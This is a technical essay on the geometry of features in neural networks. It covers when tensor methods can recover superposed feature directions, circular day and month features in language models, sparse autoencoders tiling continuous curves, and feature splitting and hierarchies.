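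A tight frame, in which directions are spread evenly over their dimensions, is much less specific than a polytope. For p directions in d dimensions, counting unknowns against conditions gives (d − 1)(p − d − 1) independent ways to change the arrangement, other than rotating it, while keeping it even. The count is zero for opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, so these are rigid. It is 2 for a pentagon and 8 for a square antiprism. For a single block of 4,096 features in 768 dimensions it is about 2.55 million, so a dictionary can use its dimensions fully and still look random in most respects. Ivanov and colleagues note that evenness alone identifies only the simplices (the triangle, the tetrahedron and their higher-dimensional relatives). To recognise other shapes, they compare the eigenspaces of the matrix of inner products with those of known symmetric patterns.

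### How the tensor method fares on each shape

The toy model's features are independent, so the formula for the fourth cumulant tensor T applies exactly. Directions in different blocks are perpendicular, as are their tensor squares, so each block can be tested separately.

The method cannot separate an opposite pair. Because (−a)⊗(−a) = a⊗a, the two features have the same tensor square, and T contains only the sum of their cumulants. Applied to 60 features in 30 mutually perpendicular opposite pairs, the method would return 30 axes. Fifth cumulants don't help either. Odd powers keep the sign, so the two contributions subtract, and the pair vanishes from the fifth-order tensor if the features are equally common. A private component of length r in each feature would separate the pair, with a least singular value of about 1.41·r.

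A triangle, as shown earlier, can rotate in its plane without changing T, and so can most other regular polygons. For N corners, T depends on the sum of cos⁴(θ − 2πj/N) over the corners j, where θ is the angle of a test direction in the plane. The expansion

cos⁴φ = 3/8 + (1/2)cos 2φ + (1/8)cos 4φ

makes the sum easy. Around a full circle of N equally spaced angles, the cos 2φ terms cancel unless N is 1 or 2, and the cos 4φ terms cancel unless N is 1, 2 or 4. For N = 3 and for every N from 5 upwards, the sum is therefore 3N/8 whatever θ is, and fourth-order data reveal the plane but not the corners. The square is an exception only because it consists of two perpendicular opposite pairs, whose axes T does reveal.

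Fourth-order cumulants cannot uniquely determine three or more directions that lie in a plane, whether or not the directions are arranged symmetrically. A fourth-order cumulant tensor on a plane has only five independent entries, while three directions and their cumulants make six unknowns.

The square antiprism fails for a similar reason. A vector and its negative have the same fourth power, so flipping the lower square through the centre doesn't change T. The eight vectors then lie equally spaced around a cone, and by the expansion above, rotating them together about the cone's axis also leaves T unchanged. The count is consistent with this failure, since there are 24 unknowns and T has only 15 distinct entries.

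Some shapes satisfy the condition in Kruskal's theorem, which concerns sums of N terms of the form uᵢ⊗vᵢ⊗yᵢ. The Kruskal rank of a set of vectors is the largest number q such that every q of them are linearly independent. If the Kruskal ranks of the uᵢ, the vᵢ and the yᵢ add up to at least 2N + 2, no other sum of N such terms gives the same array. To apply the theorem to T, we group its four indices into three sets of sizes two, one and one.

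- A tetrahedron has four independent tensor squares, and any three of its directions are independent. The ranks add up to 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, and the theorem requires 10.
- A triangle has three independent tensor squares, and any two of its directions are independent. The ranks add up to 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, and the theorem requires 8.

A simplex of d + 1 directions in d dimensions scores 3d + 1 against a requirement of 2d + 4, so it passes the test when d is at least 3. Failing the test does not prove ambiguity, but the rotation argument proves it for the triangle, where d = 2.

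We can also check the tetrahedron's success by hand. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) uses the condition that the span of the tensor squares contains no rank-one matrices except multiples of those squares. If we ignore length and place the corners at (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), their tensor squares span exactly the symmetric 3 × 3 matrices with three equal diagonal entries. The diagonal of v⊗v is v₁², v₂², v₃², so v⊗v is in the span only if v₁, v₂ and v₃ have the same size, which means v is a multiple of one of the four corners.

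The triangle's directions can be identified from fifth cumulants, which are generally not zero in the toy model. With the indices grouped as two, two and one, the k-ranks sum to 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, exactly the minimum that Kruskal's condition requires. For a pentagon the sum is also 8, but the condition requires 12. Fifth cumulants don't determine the pentagon's directions uniquely, because a symmetric fifth-order tensor on a plane has only six distinct entries and there are ten unknowns.

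| Shape | Features and dimensions | D | Fourth-order tensor | ReLU readout of one active feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 in 1 | 1/2 | finds the shared axis only | exact |
| Triangle | 3 in 2 | 2/3 | finds the plane only | exact |
| Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 | 3/4 | finds all four directions, up to sign | exact |
| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 2/5 | finds the plane only | some leakage to neighbours |
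| Square antiprism | 8 in 3 | 3/8 | directions ambiguous | some leakage to neighbours |

The trouble comes mostly from packing features into very few dimensions. The number of entries in T grows as the fourth power of the dimension, so a large block leaves far more room than small blocks with the same ratio of features to dimensions.

### Reading the strengths by sign

The tensor method fails on some shapes that are easy for a method that assumes the strengths are sparse and never negative. As the earlier two-feature example showed, the sign of the stored value identifies the active member of an opposite pair unless both are active. Recovering the features this way requires a nonlinear readout. Shi and colleagues show that for on-off features the best linear readout of such a pair explains only half the variance of each feature, however sparse the features are.

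The 30 axes from the tensor method might be good enough, since splitting each axis by sign would give all 60 features. But this requires knowing that each axis holds two features. If the two never occur together, the activations are identical to those of one feature with positive and negative strengths.

A trained autoencoder can also miss half of a pair. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports on two SAEs trained on a toy model whose weights contain pairs with cosines between −0.999 and −0.9999. In the better SAE, one latent was the best match for both members of a pair. It fired on every test sample of one feature and on none of the other, but it matched the second feature's axis with a cosine of 0.9997. A recovery score that ignores sign would therefore count both features as found. Five such cases across the two SAEs accounted for every latent that matched a feature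 but had no causal effect on it.

No decoder can distinguish "all active" from "none active" in the triangle, even if it has the exact dictionary. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the activation. For example, strengths of (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3, 0) give the same activation.

The collision is rare when features are sparse. If at least one of the three features is absent, subtracting the same amount from all three strengths until the smallest is zero recovers the correct values. When each feature is independently present on 1% of inputs, this method fails on one in a million inputs, compared with one in 10,000 for an opposite pair and one in 100 million for a tetrahedron. The toy network's own ReLU readout does worse because it is exact only when a single feature is active.

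Features arranged in a pentagon collide sooner. The vectors for the first and third corners add up to 0.62 times the vector for the second, so an input with the first and third features at strength one produces exactly the same vector as an input with only the second at strength 0.62. A method that looks for the sparsest explanation would wrongly choose the second feature when the first and third were active.

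### Whether a perturbation survives training

All of these failures concern exact shapes, and a random shift out of the block would in principle repair them. A network starts from random weights, but the objection is that training removes this randomness, because an imperfect shape has a higher loss than a perfect one.

The toy models support this objection. Elhage and colleagues followed individual features through training and found that each feature's dimensionality jumped between a few fixed values, with a sudden drop in the loss at each jump. With six features in three dimensions, arranged as two sets of three that occur together, training took several different routes to an octahedron, which they call "a strong attractor".

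Chen and colleagues prove that, in two dimensions, a regular polygon with five to eight corners is a stationary point of the loss, and that it is isolated, apart from rotations and relabelling, if every feature is a corner. A slightly distorted polygon therefore has a nonzero gradient and will move. They also started training runs with six features from a square plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. The loss settled on plateaus that match exact polygons, so the noise did not persist. The original pattern did not always persist either, since some runs moved from a square to a pentagon.

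Ivanov and colleagues show that tight frames are fixed points of training when all features are equally sparse. This doesn't prove that perturbed shapes return, because a fixed point can be unstable, in which case training can move a slightly perturbed shape further away.

In many cases, small distortions also don't change the part of the loss that comes from inputs with a single active feature. Two features 170° apart add no more to this part than two features 180° apart, as long as neither interferes with a third feature. Exact angles must therefore come from crowding or from the rarer inputs with two active features. With 2n features in n dimensions, there is no room to bend a pair without interference, and bending one by a small angle δ increases the loss by an amount proportional to δ². With fewer features, some bending is possible without increasing the loss from single active features.

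The published pictures also show cleaner arrangements than a typical run produces. Elhage and colleagues found two-dimensional models hard to optimise, and for their study of deformed pentagons they fitted each model several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss.

The two pairs in the better SAE's toy model have cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999, so each is about one degree from exactly opposite. The least singular values of their tensor squares are then about 0.02 and 0.014, which give crude sample counts of about 6 million and 25 million. Both counts are large but far smaller than a language model's training corpus. It isn't known whether the remaining degree is random or due to unfinished training, in which case it would shrink with more steps.

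A common reply is that real features differ widely in importance and frequency and are not independent, so their shapes must be distorted. Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of frequency with five features in a plane. When they made one feature more common, the other four moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Past a certain point the rare feature disappeared and the other four abruptly formed two opposite pairs.

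Correlations between features also change the shapes. Features that occur together tend to be perpendicular, or close together if there is no room for that, while features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions. In one experiment, six features formed three pairs, and the features in each pair always occurred together. When the features were sparse, they formed a hexagon with partners side by side. As they became denser, each pair merged into a single direction representing the sum of its two features. The network no longer stored the difference between them, so no perturbation could recover it.

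The shapes do deform, but not enough to make the tensor method work. A lopsided pentagon is still five directions in a plane, so it is as ambiguous at fourth order as a regular one. An opposite pair in a one-dimensional block can change only in its lengths. It would help if the features in a block each extended outside it in a different way.

Two results suggest that this can happen. Ivanov and colleagues found that in their sparser runs, features spread across several eigenspaces of F, which blurred the boundaries between blocks. These sparser runs are more relevant to language models, because most of a language model's features are presumably very sparse.

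The other result comes from a network that Scherlis and colleagues trained to compute a weighted sum of squared feature strengths, whereas the toy model of Elhage and colleagues only stores and retrieves the strengths. The average loss of this quadratic model has two parts, a penalty for columns of the wrong length and twice the total squared overlap between columns. More important features get a larger share of a dimension, and very sparse features can share dimensions even when their importance differs widely. If features are present on 1% of inputs and their strengths are uniformly distributed around zero, their importance can differ by a factor of about 90. All the features that share dimensions end up in one large block.

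In that block, every even arrangement with the right lengths has the same loss. If the lengths are equal, the gradient for 4,096 features in 768 dimensions is zero along all 2.55 million free directions counted earlier. Training would make the features spread evenly but would keep most of the differences caused by random initialisation. Evenness does not by itself make the tensor squares dependent, so such a dictionary could be highly organised and still suit the tensor method.

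Whether training erases a perturbation therefore depends on the task and on how tightly the features are packed. The objection is convincing for equal features stored in small blocks and read with a ReLU, but it does not necessarily apply to a language model. Elhage and colleagues think there is a good chance that the shapes they found are partly specific to the toy model.

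## Circles and other features with more than one dimension

Language models do contain regular shapes. Unlike the shapes in the toy models, the best-documented ones are rings on which the days of the week or the months of the year appear in calendar order. Rings are a problem for smoothed guarantees for two reasons. First, a low-order tensor method fails on seven directions in one plane, just as it did on the pentagon. Second, if the model represents a continuous angle, there may be no list of seven directions to recover.

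### Defining a feature with several dimensions

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) defines a d-dimensional feature as a function that assigns d numbers to every input on which it is active. Any two one-dimensional features could be combined to fit this definition, so the paper adds a test for whether a feature is really multidimensional. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of independent parts, and separate directions for each breed of dog are an example of parts that are never active together. A feature that doesn't split either way is irreducible.

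Real data rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest fraction of points with one coordinate close to zero, over all rotations and shifts. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

They search for such features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Two latents could rebuild a ring only if both were active on almost every input, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A large SAE should therefore use many latents that point in different directions around the ring, with high cosine similarity between neighbours. So they group the columns of the learned dictionary D by cosine similarity, rebuild activations from one group at a time, and plot the results using principal component analysis (PCA),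 which finds the perpendicular axes along which points vary most.

Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small (n = 768) into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of the clusters. Three contained rings, one for the days of the week, one for the months and one for the years of the twentieth century. On a combined score, these clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of the 1,000, respectively. In layer 8 of the larger Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and found rings only for the days and the months. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses most of them.

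The days of the week in GPT-2 are a less clear example of an irreducible feature than a synthetic one. Their mixture index is 0.48 and their separability index is 0.95 bits, compared with 0.18 and 2.68 bits for the synthetic feature.

The test also has a gap, because it covers only two-dimensional projections. Suppose each day has a private component outside the plane of the ring. Then some direction in the full space separates Monday from the other six days, which all have the same coordinate along it. A narrow band around that coordinate contains six sevenths of the points, so in the full space the days count as seven one-dimensional features. A ring can therefore pass the test in its plane and still be an ordinary part of a dictionary.

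### Whether the models use the rings

Engels and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The 7 days and 7 durations give 49 weekday problems, and the 12 months and 12 durations give 144 month problems.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

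GPT-2 has the rings but can't do the arithmetic, so a ring's presence doesn't show that a model computes with it. In the other two models, researchers intervened on the ring directly.

1. Take the activations at the day or month token and keep their five leading principal components.
2. Fit a linear map from these five numbers to a circle, with the days or months evenly spaced in order.
3. Replace the activation's position on the circle with that of a different day or month, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the prompts.
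4. Let the model finish, and compare its scores for the original answer and for the answer that fits the new day or month.

In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation. It usually worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest unchanged.

Step 2 uses the known order of the days, so the experimenters partly chose the circle. In a second test on Mistral 7B, they instead took the plane from the SAE cluster and fitted only the circle within it. At layer 8, the average score difference was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the first method (more negative means a stronger effect). When they reused the layer 8 fits at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, but the first method's fit gave 0.03. They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and the model's answer depended mainly on the angle.

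So the plane is sufficient for this task. The intervention overwrites whatever lies outside the plane, so this result doesn't show that the representation is flat, and other tasks may need what was overwritten.

### Why the order of the days needs explaining

In the simplest account of superposition, features overlap only because the model lacks room to make them perpendicular. The total amount of overlap matters, but it doesn't matter which features overlap. Related features often have high cosine similarity, which fits this account poorly. Adding the assumption that features which occur together tend to lie close together would explain why the days of the week form a cluster.

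The seven days of the week can be placed around a circle in 360 different orders, if rotations and reflections count as the same, and the twelve months in about 20 million. Someone who knew what every feature meant and when it was active, but placed the directions at random, would lose information that the model uses to do calendar arithmetic. On this argument, the superposition hypothesis does not explain why Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

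The cosines between all pairs of directions determine the whole arrangement except for an overall rotation, so an account that includes every correlation also includes the order. But such an account takes the correlations as given, and we still need to know where they come from.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trace these circles to the text. They trained the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on real word statistics. Each input lists which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding words like "the", occur in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. The features are known, as in the earlier toy models, but their correlations are realistic. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and PCA on the raw month counts already gives a circle.

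A network can exploit such correlations. If n principal components capture most of the variation in the data, a linear autoencoder does best by keeping exactly those components. The overlap between "December" and "Christmas" then helps, because seeing one word is evidence for the other. This solution also uses smaller weights. The squared lengths of its columns add up to n, whereas they would add up to m if each of m features had its own column of length one. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the totals are 1,000 and 10,000. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the principal-component solution.

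Whether the network forms circles or opposite pairs depends on its number of hidden dimensions, n. With 12 synthetic features correlated in a ring, the ReLU autoencoder reproduced the ring when n was below 6. It used opposite pairs from n = 6 to n = 10, and at n = 12 the features were perpendicular. With the Wikipedia words, clusters of related words were distinct at n = 200 and weaker at n = 800, but they reappeared at n = 800 when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

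One network can use both mechanisms. At n = 800, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, and another 4,073 words needed the ReLU. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but related words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the blocks that contained the word.

This explains the order of the months in a small network. A two-layer transformer trained to list the words it had seen also arranged the months in a circle. But the same explanation doesn't account for the circles in networks that learn addition modulo 113, because no pair of numbers is more common than any other in their training data. Prieto and colleagues attribute these circles to "value-coding" features, which represent quantities the network needs for its calculation, such as the sine and cosine of an angle.

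Only departures from a pattern matter for smoothed analysis, so the order itself is harmless. Frequent words seem to depart from the pattern more than rare ones do. Words that the network reconstructs poorly still land in the right cluster, so they probably have a place in the pattern but depart from it only slightly.

### What a flat ring costs the tensor method

If the ring is exactly flat, its directions lie in a plane, and their ℓ-th tensor powers span at most ℓ + 1 dimensions, because a homogeneous polynomial of degree ℓ in two variables has ℓ + 1 coefficients. Seven directions therefore can't have independent tensor powers below order six. At order six, the powers are independent provided that no two directions lie on the same line. For a regular heptagon, the least singular value at order six is 0.33, which is comfortably large.

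Twelve evenly spaced months never become independent, whatever the order, because January and July form an opposite pair.

Independent sixth powers still don't give an algorithm for sixth-order data. Jennrich's method needs two groups of indices in which the powers are independent, plus one more index, so it needs data of order 6 + 6 + 1 = 13. An array of that order has about 3 × 10³⁷ entries when n = 768. Someone who already knew the plane could work with 14 numbers, but even then, thirteenth moments of real activations would depend almost entirely on a few extreme values.

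A regular heptagon also hides its orientation until order seven. The cosine expansion used earlier for polygons shows that the average of the ℓ-th powers around the heptagon is the same in every direction for ℓ up to 6. At ℓ = 7 it becomes

(1/64)·cos 7θ

where θ is the angle between the test direction and a corner. If the strengths are symmetric about zero, all odd orders vanish and the orientation first appears at order 14.

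Even a seventh-order tensor helps only if we already know that the shape is a regular heptagon. On a plane, this tensor has eight distinct entries, but seven unknown directions with seven unknown weights make 14 unknowns. In practice, the days of the week are not equally common, which can reveal an orientation at a lower order but doesn't add entries to the tensor.

Day names also exclude one another, since a token can't be both Monday and Tuesday, but the formula for the fourth cumulant tensor T assumes that features are independent. The exclusion has little effect on T when the family of features is rare. If 1% of tokens are day names, the exclusion adds cross terms to T that are about 2% of the main term.

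Engels and colleagues found that the first principal component of these GPT-2 clusters measures intensity, and the circle appears in the second and third. They suggest thinking of the structure as a cone rather than a flat ring. Each day's direction then lies on the cone's surface and combines a part that all the days share with a part that gives the day's position on the circle.

Moving from a plane to a circular cone adds one dimension to the vectors, but it raises the number of dimensions spanned by their tensor powers of order ℓ from ℓ + 1 to 2ℓ + 1. The vectors for the seven days therefore become linearly independent at order three. The vectors for opposite months no longer lie on one line, because they share a component along the cone's axis.

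| Arrangement | Seven days independent from order | Twelve months independent from order |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ring | 6 | never |
| Ring on a cone | 3 | 6 |
| Ring with perpendicular private components | 1 | 1 |

On a cone, Jennrich's method would need order 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 for the days, which is still impractical for n = 768, and T alone still can't determine the orientation of an evenly spaced ring. Private components solve the problem with much less computation. They make the directions themselves independent and give the tensor squares a least singular value of about 1.41·r, where r is the length of the private component.

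### How flat the real rings are

A circle in a PCA plot is poor evidence of flatness. Take twelve month directions of the form

aⱼ = √0.1·cⱼ + √0.9·uⱼ

where the cⱼ are evenly spaced around a unit circle and the uⱼ are perpendicular to the circle's plane and to one another. Neighbouring months have a cosine of only 0.087. Yet the two leading principal components of these twelve directions show a perfect twelve-sided polygon. They contain about 27% of the variance, and the private components have length 0.95.

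In the network of Prieto and colleagues, the twelve months form a circle in the leading two components at n = 1,000. But a linear readout of which months are present explains 98% of the variance (R² = 0.98). Two numbers can't linearly determine twelve separate quantities, so the month directions must extend well outside the plane of the circle. A three-dimensional plot already shows them rising and falling around the circle. As n grows further, the month directions become perpendicular to one another and the circle disappears.

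The evidence for real language models is less direct. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran PCA on GPT-2's layer 7 activations for prompts containing days, months and other time words. They needed 14 components to explain 90% of the variance, some of which comes from the surrounding sentences. When they used only the part of the activation that an SAE attributes to time words, they needed 10. These figures cover several kinds of time word at once, so they don't measure how flat the ring of days is, but they are consistent with a ring that is far from flat.

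Dalili and Mahdavi also measured clusters of SAE latents. For each cluster of more than three latents, they divided the number of latents by the number of dimensions needed to explain 80% of the variance among their decoder directions. The median ratio was 1.67 in Mistral 7B and 2.18 in GPT-2. They take the clusters as evidence that several latents share a low-dimensional structure.

The ratios look less striking next to two reference cases. A flat ring of p latents needs two dimensions, so its ratio is p/2, or 3.5 for seven latents. At the other extreme, all the latents have the same cosine with one another and no further structure. After PCA subtracts their mean, the variance is spread evenly over p − 1 dimensions, and the ratio is between 1.25 and 1.5. Mistral's 1.67 is close to this unstructured case. GPT-2's clusters are flatter, but still far from planar if they are of typical size,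 which is about 25 latents (25,000 latents in 1,000 clusters).

These ratios allow a rough estimate of r. It is an inference from the published medians, not a measurement. Assume that a cluster is a flat ring plus perpendicular private components of equal length, and let f be the private components' share of the variance. If the average cosine between latents is c, then

r² = f·(1 − c)

A ratio of 1.67 could come from five latents in three dimensions, which requires f to be between 0.4 and 0.8. With c = 0.5, this gives r between 0.45 and 0.63. A ratio of 2.18 could come from 24 latents in 11 dimensions, which gives f of about 0.37 and r of about 0.43. If the average cosine were as high as 0.9, r would still be at least about 0.2, and the smallest singular value of the tensor squares would be at least about 0.27.

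On these numbers, shared geometry within a typical cluster would not stop the tensor method. The estimate has three weaknesses.

- The shared part may have more than two dimensions, in which case r is smaller.
- The typical cluster is not a ring, and the days could be flatter than the median.
- The clusters belong to the learned dictionary D, so part of r may be the SAE's own error.

Comparing SAEs trained from different random seeds would help with the last problem, because a real departure should recur in every run, unlike a random error.

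### Continuous curves

This section has so far treated the days of the week as seven features in a ring, but the model may instead represent time as a continuous angle, with the day names marking seven values of it. Engels and colleagues found some support for this. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" does. On the month ring, "winter" falls between December and January.

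Value-coding is easiest to study in small networks. In the modular addition network of Prieto and colleagues, replacing everything outside the value-coding subspace with its average reduced accuracy from 100% to 94%, while removing that subspace reduced it to 3%. In a second network, trained to identify which of two US cities lies further north or west, the embeddings contained a map from which a linear readout could predict the coordinates of unseen cities with an R² of 0.98. These networks are more naturally described by a few coordinates that take many values than by a separate feature direction for each item, such as a city.

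A continuous circle has no finite true dictionary, but an SAE still has to return a finite list of latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an SAE can capture the curve. It can do so globally, with a small group of latents whose span contains the whole curve, or locally, by tiling the curve with latents that each cover a short stretch.

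A circular feature does not determine a unique set of dictionary directions. Engels and colleagues trained SAEs with ten latents on points spread evenly around a circle. Two runs with different seeds reached almost the same loss, 1.27 and 1.28, but learned different directions. A global solution, which uses axes spanning the circle's plane, doesn't fix the directions either, because the axes can be rotated within the plane.

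How many tiles a curve needs depends on how many latents may be active at once. Two perpendicular directions rebuild every point of a circle exactly if both may be active and their strengths may be negative. If only one may be active, an error of at most 5% takes 32 directions, or 63 if strengths can't be negative. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general lower bound. For a feature of dimension d and a limit of k < d active latents, the number of latents must grow at least as fast as

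(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where t is the length of the feature's vector and ε is the allowed error. With k = 1 and d = 8, halving the error multiplies the bound by 128.

An SAE may tile even when tiling is unnecessary. Dalili and Mahdavi show that adding any new direction to a perpendicular basis lowers the best achievable loss when points are spread evenly over a sphere of fixed radius and the penalty on the sum of the latents is moderate. With the new direction, one latent can represent some points that previously required several.

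Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worried that a large SAE could waste most of its latents by continuing to use them on a common curve instead of on rare features. In one simulation with a single such curve, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Their own experiments suggest the opposite for realistic data. On hollow spheres, adding latents kept reducing the SAEs' loss, in some cases up to at least 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving at about 2d latents, enough for one positive and one negative latent along each axis. Real features do vary in intensity, as the cone in GPT-2 shows.

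Dalili and Mahdavi found consistent results when they trained TopK SAEs on synthetic features of known dimension. With enough active latents, the SAEs used about 8 latents for a four-dimensional feature and 32 for a sixteen-dimensional one. Halving the number of active latents spread the sixteen-dimensional features over 647 latents on average and made the reconstruction much worse, but the SAEs still used 8 for the four-dimensional features.

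The encoder probably explains why varying intensity stops the tiling. Dalili and Mahdavi's proof of the lower loss assumes the best possible code for each point. On a hollow circle, a ReLU latent's threshold selects a fixed arc, but when intensity varies, a point can move outward and cross the threshold without changing its angle. A single pass through such an encoder therefore can't easily keep each latent to its own arc.

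Researchers have not settled whether SAEs trained on language models tile curves. Fine tiling would produce nearly parallel latents, which Michaud and colleagues looked for in SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Few latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the SAE they examined closely, those neighbours never fired. This makes very fine tiling unlikely in those SAEs, but the search would not detect coarse tiling. Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 latents that respond to month names in an SAE for Mistral 7B, and they report that Bhalla and colleagues also saw curves split across redundant latents in language models.

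Smoothing can't make the tiles into a true dictionary, because moving nearby points independently would break the curve apart. The curve could still ripple through many dimensions outside its plane, which would give widely separated points components that they don't share. But as tiles get closer together, their directions converge. The tensor squares of two directions an angle δ apart have a least singular value of sin δ, so the least singular value for tiles evenly spaced around a flat circle is at most about 0.1 with 63 tiles and about 0.006 with 1,000.

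The plane that contains a circle is a much better target for recovery than the tiles, because it is the same whichever tiles the SAE learns. When Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with 64 latents on two circles in perpendicular planes, clustering the latents recovered both planes almost exactly. Dalili and Mahdavi build the grouping into the autoencoder by replacing single latents with groups that switch on together. For a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, they prove that the best solution uses one group and recovers the feature's subspace. Their proof doesn't cover activations that are sums of several features, the case that matters for a language model.

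## Feature splitting and hierarchies of concepts

Wider autoencoders also split concepts unrelated to circles. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with 512 to more than 131,000 latents on a one-layer transformer. A small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, feature splitting replaced it with three latents: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII text.

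Splitting alone doesn't show that the model arranges its features in a tree, with specific concepts clustered around general ones, because the SAE's objective can reward splitting even when the data contain no tree. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions and so had only two true features. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two latents.

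### The search for canonical units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether SAEs of some width find canonical units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents.

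One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to add latents to it from a larger SAE. When a latent had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE, adding it usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing something. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 fell below this threshold, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding latents with a closer match usually made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE then represented the same thing twice.

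Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, which is the reverse of splitting. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE can describe every coloured shape with six latents, two of them active at a time. If it is wide enough to have nine latents, one for each combination, the sparsity penalty favours those because only one is active at a time.

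To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder columns of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them per column. It split the "Einstein" latent into parts for scientists, Germany, famous people and words starting with a capital E, among others. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the columns. If the columns were random vectors in 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of each. Fitting the directions to those random columns would raise that figure, but surely not to 55%.

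So the columns of a wide SAE share parts more than random columns would. This describes the learned dictionary D. As Shi and colleagues point out, the meta-SAE reconstructs decoder weights and does not test activations or interventions, so we can't conclude that the model itself builds its representation of Einstein from these parts.

### Hierarchies in the model itself

Some evidence for hierarchies doesn't depend on SAEs. Park and colleagues (2025) studied the unembedding layer, which holds one vector for each token and turns the final activation into scores for the next token. In their account, a parent concept's vector is perpendicular to the difference between a child's vector and the parent's, and sibling concepts form the corners of a simplex. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method handles only single-token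 concepts, which excludes "Babe Ruth".

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces hierarchical geometry to how often words appear near one another, much as Prieto and colleagues did for the months. It uses symmetric parts of WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree by meaning. In both language models and word2vec, an older method for turning words into vectors, the leading principal components of the word vectors separate broad categories and later components separate finer ones. The paper concludes that hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions.

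The exactly perpendicular version is still a useful test case. Let the parent's vector be p and the child's be p + q, where q is perpendicular to p and equally long. The cosine between the parent's and child's vectors is then 1/√2, or about 0.71. A small perturbation can't lower it enough for algorithms that need nearly orthogonal directions, as with the earlier cosine of 0.7.

The tensor squares have a much larger least singular value. It is 0.71 for a parent and one child, and still 0.17 for a parent with 100 children whose vectors q are all perpendicular to one another. So this hierarchy meets the main geometric condition of the smoothed guarantees without any perturbation, but the pattern in which its features fire causes problems.

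### Dogs and labradors

Suppose "dog" has the direction a₁ and "labrador" has the perpendicular direction a₂, and that "labrador" fires only when "dog" does. If every feature fires with strength one, the activation is 0 when there is no dog, a₁ + a₂ for a labrador, and a₁ for any other dog. Two dictionaries fit these data perfectly. The additive dictionary represents a labrador with two latents, a₁ and a₂, while the absorbed dictionary uses a single latent in the direction a₁ + a₂, which already includes "dog".

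| Dictionary | Code for another dog | Code for a labrador | Sum of latents for a labrador | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: a₁ and a₂ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Absorbed: a₁ and (a₁ + a₂)/√2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The absorbed dictionary is sparser, whether we count active latents or add up their strengths. This holds even when a₁ and a₂ aren't perpendicular. If their cosine is c, the strengths in the absorbed dictionary add up to √(2 + 2c), which is below 2 unless the two directions coincide.

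The coherence of the model's dictionary therefore depends on which list we decide to call its dictionary. The activations are the same either way.

Perturbing the directions can't settle the matter. Ignoring the lengths of the columns, the absorbed dictionary is AT, where T is the matrix that adds the first column to the second:

x = Az = (AT)(T⁻¹z)

The absorbed dictionary works because T⁻¹z is non-negative and at least as sparse as z for every code z that occurs. This condition doesn't depend on A, so if we shift a₁ and a₂ at random, the new AT fits the new data just as well as the new A does.

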